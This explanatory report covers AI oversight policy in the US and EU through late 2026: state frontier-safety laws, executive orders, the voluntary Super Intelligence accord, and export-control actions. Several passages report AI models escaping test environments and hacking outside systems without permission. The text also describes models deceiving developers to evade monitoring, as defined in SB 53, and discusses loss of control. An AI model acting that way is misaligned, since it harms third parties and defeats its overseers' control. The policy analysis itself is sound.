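# Pressure on governments to loosen AI oversight, and the safety concerns of technology insiders

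## What counts as AI oversight, and who are the insiders?

AI oversight is the power of public authorities to learn what AI developers do, to test or audit it, and to order changes or impose penalties. Since 2025, several governments have repealed, postponed or tried to override rules that grant this power, mostly arguing that such rules slow down a technology that economic and military strength may depend on. Over the same period, some of the people who build the most capable AI systems have warned that these systems could do great harm and have asked for more control over them.

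Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. PBS names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs" that build them. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in a model's training as a stand-in. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and New York also requires that the computation cost more than $100 million. All three states count a developer as large once its yearly revenue passes $500 million. The European Union's threshold, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but crossing it only creates a presumption that the model is powerful enough for the strictest rules.

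### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The mildest form of oversight is a published safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will recognize a dangerous model and what it will do about one. California made these frameworks compulsory for large developers in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Each company sets its own danger thresholds, but if it breaks its framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For the smallest company the law counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

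The next form of oversight is incident reporting, through which a government learns about events as well as plans. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. A model that broke into another company's computers, hurt nobody and did modest damage would probably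 not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public gets an anonymized yearly summary from 2027.

Government testing frees officials from depending on the developer's own account. In the United States, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify. The European version is compulsory. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents under *Article 91*. If those are not enough, its AI Office can test the model itself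 under *Article 92*, with access that may extend to source code. A developer that refuses access faces fines.

A third-party audit is a check of a developer's safety measures by an organization the developer does not control. It can cover more than a test of one model because the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its law sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that the process works.

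Corrective orders let an authority act on what it finds. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

The strongest instrument is the power to block a release until the developer has permission, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do with drugs. Some officials in the Trump administration likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the June order rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The EU does not require a general licence for frontier models either, though the Commission can restrict a model once it has grounds to.

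This ranking is rough because an instrument's legal force matters as much as its type. A compulsory government test backed by fines, for example, is stronger than an audit that a company arranges for itself.

### Law and promise

Unlike a legal duty, a voluntary commitment does not bind a company that has changed its mind, because no court or agency can enforce it as law.

American administrations of both parties have relied on such commitments. In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced safety promises from seven companies, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. Some of the promises called for third-party oversight but, O'Brien and Miller reported at the time, did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

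President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The third layer resembles the Illinois audit, but the accord creates no regulatory requirement, so a company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would break no law. Trump called the accord morally binding. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

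Promises can also become law. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state. Europe has a quicker route. Under Article 93, if a developer under investigation offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. Even the accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

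A promise is even weaker when its terms are secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping it. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it the next month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the president, Congress and the states all make AI rules. The president directs federal agencies through executive orders, which are quick to issue and cancel. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. Congress passes statutes, which bind companies directly and can override (preempt) state law. States pass their own laws, and California, New York and Illinois have done so for frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described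 a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. California's SB 53 already includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national governments amend and adopt them. The main AI law is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU published in July 2024. National authorities enforce most of it, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

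The Act sorts uses of AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register the systems, according to guidance from the European Commission. A system is high-risk if it does sensitive work in a listed area, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. The third level requires only openness. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The Act places no duties on the remaining systems. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group.

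General-purpose models have separate rules, which Parliament and the Council added during the negotiations. A model is the trained core, and it becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on an OpenAI model, the firm is responsible for a high-risk system and OpenAI for the model. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the 10²⁵ threshold helps to identify.

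The split matters for judging what Europe has loosened. A 2026 amendment moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

### How governments loosen oversight

Governments can weaken a rule in several ways, some of which leave its text unchanged. Suppose a rule requires a developer, before releasing a frontier model, to have an outside auditor check its safety measures and to file the report with a regulator, or pay a large fine.

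| Form of loosening | What happens to the audit |
|---|---|
| Repeal | Lawmakers delete the duty. Developers may release models unaudited, and the regulator loses its right to a report. |
| Postponement | The duty stays on the books but starts two years later. Every model released in the meantime escapes it. |
| Narrower scope | The duty now covers only the very largest models, or only the risk of biological weapons. Other models or dangers go unchecked. |
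| Preemption | A federal law displaces the state law behind the duty. The audit survives only if the federal law contains one too. |
| Weak enforcement | The duty stands, but the regulator has few staff or cannot impose fines. A developer that skips the audit loses little. |
| Replacement by a promise | Lawmakers drop the duty and companies pledge to hire auditors. Each company chooses the auditor, the questions and whether to publish. |

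Narrowing a law's definitions can reduce oversight less visibly than repeal, as the history of SB 53 shows. According to a California State Assembly analysis, before the bill passed, lawmakers limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, and exempted developers with revenue under $500 million from the fuller transparency report. Neither change removed a rule already in force, and there is a reasonable case for sparing small firms. But limiting the incident categories has a drawback, because regulators often learn of a danger in time through near misses.

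A law can also be designed with weak enforcement from the start. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

Some changes only appear to loosen oversight. For example, if Congress preempted a state's audit requirement and imposed a stricter federal one, oversight would increase. Similarly, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, provided the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

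### Insiders, investors and outside scientists

An insider is a current or former employee, executive or founder of a company that builds frontier models. Insiders differ considerably in what they know and what they stand to gain.

Staff such as safety researchers and engineers are closest to the evidence, including test results that the public may never see, but they rarely decide what the company does about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff also risk losing their jobs, and often shares, if they speak out. SB 53 gives its special whistleblower protection only to a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety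 incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Former employees can usually speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date.

Executives see more of the company, including its finances and release plans. They also answer to shareholders, and their public statements can serve as marketing or lobbying. Founders often hold both an executive post and a large stake, and their motives can be hard to separate. Basu describes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief executive, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Yet Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning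 is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, though it may well be sincere.

Owning part of a company does not make an investor an insider. Investors may know a company's accounts well but little about its safety tests, and they gain when it grows. CGTN, citing Politico, reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, called the president to warn that the testing order would slow innovation. Sacks and Amodei also read the September accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

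Outside scientists, such as university researchers, have no stake in a lab's success unless they take its money, but they mostly study what companies choose to show them. Laws can give them more access. For example, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### Loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A system without feelings or malice could cause this by pursuing a badly specified goal, if it could also copy itself elsewhere or deceive the people monitoring it. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. These unauthorized actions did not amount to loss of control,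 because the company could still shut the models down.

SB 53 treats loss of control as a practical risk. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and loss of control that kills or injures someone is a reportable incident. The statute does not define "loss of control", so people could disagree about when it has happened.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. One model designs experiments, writes the code and analyzes the results. This research yields a better model, which does the next round faster or better, and the cycle repeats. AI that helps human researchers is a partial version, because people still choose the questions and check the answers. In the full version, the cycle could run with little human involvement. The speed of this cycle is uncertain. Better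 models might speed up every round, but experiments take time and chips are limited, so progress could also level off.

The two ideas are linked because a faster cycle leaves people less time to find a fault in one model before it helps to build the next. Much of this would also happen inside a company before any release, so an audit or a 30-day government test tied to release might come too late. SB 53 partly covers this gap. It requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state a summary, by default every three months.

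## What has the US government withdrawn, and what replaced it?

### Biden's order and its repeal

The federal government came closest to compulsory oversight of frontier models with an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the states later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the model's weights. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

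Officials could read the results but could not use the order to block a release or demand a fix. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Much of the rest of the order required federal agencies to write guidance on topics such as discrimination and AI's effects on workers.

President Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), his administration cancelled the requirement to share safety test results as it shifted federal policy from oversight toward rapid growth. Federal testing continued, but the government saw only what companies agreed to show it. The Commerce Department had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the office responsible for them survived under a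 new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, set out the new approach. It consists mainly of instructions to federal agencies, such as removing rules that slow AI down and speeding up permits for data centers. It places few demands on developers, but it also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, this one against state AI laws.

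### The turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find software flaws that other systems missed. Such a model helps attackers break into systems as well as helping defenders patch them, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. About a week later OpenAI revealed a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and also restricted access to it. The Miami Herald, citing CNBC, attributed the administration's change of course to unease over Mythos.

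The government first expanded its testing agreements with AI companies. In early May it announced deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

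Officials then disagreed about how much further to go. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the options included a formal government review of every new model before release, while some officials wanted early access without the power to block a release. The draft order that reached the president in May took the milder approach. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

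Even this version failed at first. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing on May 21 and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies from within Trump's own movement had pushed the other way, urging him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

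Trump signed a revised order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as Executive Order 14409. The main change was to cut the 90 days to 30.

The order binds only government agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian federal networks. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates finding software flaws and distributing patches. Within 60 days, several agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and design the voluntary framework for developers.

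Under that framework, developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. They face no penalty for declining all three. Some press accounts got this wrong. Bhutia, for example, wrote in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that the order made screening compulsory for all cutting-edge models 30 days before release. The 30 days are also counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model.

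The June order offers officials access to models so they can run their own tests, which is better than reading the developer's results under Biden's order. But it guarantees the government less, because a company that wants to hide a problem can refuse access. The June order is also narrower, because its benchmark measures only hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

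### How officials applied it

The government's strongest intervention came ten days after the signing and did not use the new framework. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

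The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security noted at the time in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but Reuters later obtained the letter. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert timeline), after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against the abuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities.

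This did not formally contradict the June order, whose clause on mandatory licensing provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes it, leaving the government's powers under other laws untouched. But one letter took two commercial models off the market for 18 days, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell them again. For the company, the effect was probably much the same as that of a licensing requirement. The episode probably made the models somewhat safer, but it gave other developers no published standard for judging whether their next model would also be taken off the market.

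OpenAI came under similar control without a formal directive. Around the time the restrictions on Anthropic ended, OpenAI agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a handful of American organizations that the White House had approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who received both companies' strongest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) calls the scheme the Gold Eagle programme and adds that the White House still described participation as voluntary. The GPT-5.6 agreement fits the account of CNBC's anonymous sources, which would be weak evidence on its own.

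The White House briefed leading companies on the finished framework on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that its secrecy left even American allies guessing. What is known comes mostly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it clearly defined neither term. Officials want to review models that are nearly ready to launch, so they would see little of what happens during training. But the rules would reportedly limit how a company's own employees use a model during the review. If so, the framework would address internal use, which most earlier proposals ignored.

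Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly reach them anyway. Smaller American developers also worry that if customers come to treat government review as a seal of approval, companies whose models cannot enter the review will lose business.

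Nolan found critics on several sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that rules meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies have read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give the job to a civilian agency, argued that people should be able to see and question the oversight. These critics want very different amounts of regulation, which makes their shared objection to secrecy somewhat more credible.

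### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during tests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump responded on September 29 with a 308-word accord, and the same day he ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", his preferred term. Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips.

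The accord says that companies which train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in turn.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether the model does what its makers intend) during both training and deployment. The clause names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", an obvious response to the summer's incidents.
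2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

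The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. None of these promises is legally binding.

The design resembles the way banks and listed companies handle financial risk, and it would be an improvement at a company that had none of these layers. Its weak point is that the reports go to the company's own board, whereas Biden's order sent test results to the government. If a board reads an alarming audit and decides to release the model anyway, officials may never hear of it.

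Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not suggest any members. A board with its own staff and access to the auditors' reports could partly fill the gap, but an advisory panel that met a few times a year would do little to fill it.

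The Biden White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 are the natural comparison.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside check | Outside red-teamers, but no auditor of the company's controls | Independent auditor or evaluator |
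| Who learns the results | Governments and other companies receive information on risks; the public receives reports on each model's limits | A committee of the company's board |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or similar labels | Nothing in the four layers |
| Role of the board | None specified | Independent committee oversees the controls |

The accord is better than the older commitments on how a company checks itself. Red-teaming loses much of its value unless independent experts validate it, according to a 2023 article in Tech Policy Press, and the accord's third layer partly addresses that criticism. The older commitments were better on openness and covered harms to the public, such as deceptive images, that the accord leaves out. Microsoft and Amazon signed the commitments in 2023 but did not sign the accord in 2026.

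Neither document is itself enforceable. Wheeler (2023) wrote that the Federal Trade Commission was charged with enforcing the earlier promises, but that overstates the commitments, which gave the agency no new powers. The FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. Bringing such a case would be a slow and uncertain way to correct a safety failure.

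### Is a promise enough?

David Robinson told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom. He was a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, shortly before the accord's critics began to gather. He added that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart, and that he expected very serious safety challenges soon. His doubts about self-policing are more informative than most because he has seen from the inside how a leading lab makes safety decisions.

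His point about speed can also support the other side. If models change every few weeks, a detailed statute may be out of date before it takes effect, while companies can revise their own controls overnight. But speed makes mistakes more likely, and a firm racing its competitors has a reason to skip a slow check. A law could handle both problems by setting a fixed duty, such as letting in an outside auditor before each release, and leaving technical details to standards that are easier to update.

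Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had already made the argument about competition in a 2024 Brookings article. He and his co-author called for enforceable safety standards for every company, because without them some firms would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the damage. Competition is a stronger objection to the accord than doubts about the signatories' sincerity, because even an honest company will struggle to keep an expensive promise if a rival quietly drops the same one. The accord also doesn't cover developers that never signed.

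The administration argues that the companies can be trusted to govern themselves and that new rules would make the country lose its lead. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". Earlier in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Huang made a more serious version of the argument at the White House, where, Basu reported, he said that companies earn trust through safety. This argument has some merit, since businesses will not give sensitive work to a model that breaks into other people's systems. But customers can only punish failures they hear about, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

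### More control for the security agencies

While the general safety duties disappeared, the security agencies gained influence over individual companies. They did so partly through export controls and partly through the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of defense work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

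The government was inconsistent about the designation. By early May 2026 the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around it and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios. The courts have also split. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Amodei signed the accord at the White House four days later. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills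 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This kind of control can be forceful, but it does not replace the oversight the government gave up. Biden's reporting duty applied to every developer above a published threshold, whereas a designation or an export order applies to one company at a time, for reasons officials may keep secret, and covers only the security agencies' concerns. In May, when the June order seemed to have been abandoned, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without settled rules, officials would seek access through back channels on terms that varied from case to case. Trump did sign the order, but much of what they feared happened anyway.

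In the latest example, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The request has an obvious safety rationale, because publishing such a weakness too early could expose banks and hospitals before they can switch to better cryptography. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop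 their models from helping people develop new attacks.

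## Why do US state AI laws still stand?

State AI laws have survived mainly because the president cannot cancel them and Congress has refused to. Congress could preempt all of them with one sentence in a federal statute, and Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to pass such a provision.

### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort, and Republicans put the ban in the budget bill that President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not have blocked it alone. But state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The margin exaggerates the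 opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to lose. Still, the ban was hard to defend because it would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing.

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add similar language to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because few members want to vote against the military. Trump backed the idea, writing that China would "easily catch us" unless one federal standard replaced 50 state ones. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill". Congress left the language out of the final bill.

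### The order of December 2025

Trump then turned to his own agencies with an executive order signed on December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, which had to include those that make AI models alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could be a problem for frontier safety laws, which mostly require companies to disclose information.

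The order also puts financial pressure on states. As far as federal law allows, a state with a law on the Commerce list loses its "non-deployment" funds from a $42 billion federal broadband program, which are the funds it can spend on things other than building networks. Other agencies must look at whether they can attach conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period, which would leave the law on the books but protecting no one. But a grant condition needs support in the statute behind the grant, and a state that loses money can sue.

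Section 8 requires two White House advisers to draft a statute preempting state laws that conflict with the order. The draft cannot preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most matters concerning data centers and computing infrastructure, or on how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions limit only what the White House proposes to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

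None of this displaces a state law by itself, because an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law through a regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The order directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law. Congress has not given either agency explicit authority over AI models, so states would have good grounds to challenge an attempt by either one to preempt their laws. The order also calls for a federal statute, which strongly suggests that the administration recognizes this problem.

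The task force's argument about interstate commerce is also weaker than it sounds. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the pigs were raised in other states. The Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere.

The order did not stop the two largest frontier safety laws still in preparation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

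### The court cases so far

States have won early court rulings, though on narrow grounds. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. The state told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

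In July 2026 xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts that were not in the original picture. Each violation can cost $500,000. The company argued that the ban violates free speech, and the US Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The court refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reasons as xAI's three-month delay in suing and a lack of irreparable harm. The judge also found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The company has appealed.

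A ruling about delay does not settle whether the Minnesota law is constitutional. Neither case concerns a frontier safety law. But if the appeals court in the California case decides that forcing companies to disclose information about their training data violates free speech, companies could try the same argument against compulsory safety frameworks.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado did repeal its law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-driven decisions, such as in hiring or lending, that disadvantage protected groups. The law, passed in 2024, was the first broad state statute of its kind, and the legislature had already postponed it in August 2025. Even after the repeal, the Trump administration continued to single out the law in a proposal against state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, July 2026).

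The December order had used Colorado's law as its main example, claiming that it might force models to produce false results. Federal pressure may therefore have contributed to the repeal but can't fully explain it, because the state had postponed the law four months before Trump signed the order. The law had also led to a court fight, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* calls the test case. Repeal usually makes a challenge to the old text pointless, so that fight is unlikely to decide much about other states' laws.

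### The three frontier safety laws

California's SB 53 followed an earlier bill that failed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people would use them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

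Two of the vetoed ideas have since become law in other states. New York adopted the 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois adopted the annual audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
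| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report incidents | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; undergo audits |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Set separately by the state |
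| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The three laws are similar enough that one set of documents will satisfy much of what they all require. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, supports the laws but points out two weaknesses.

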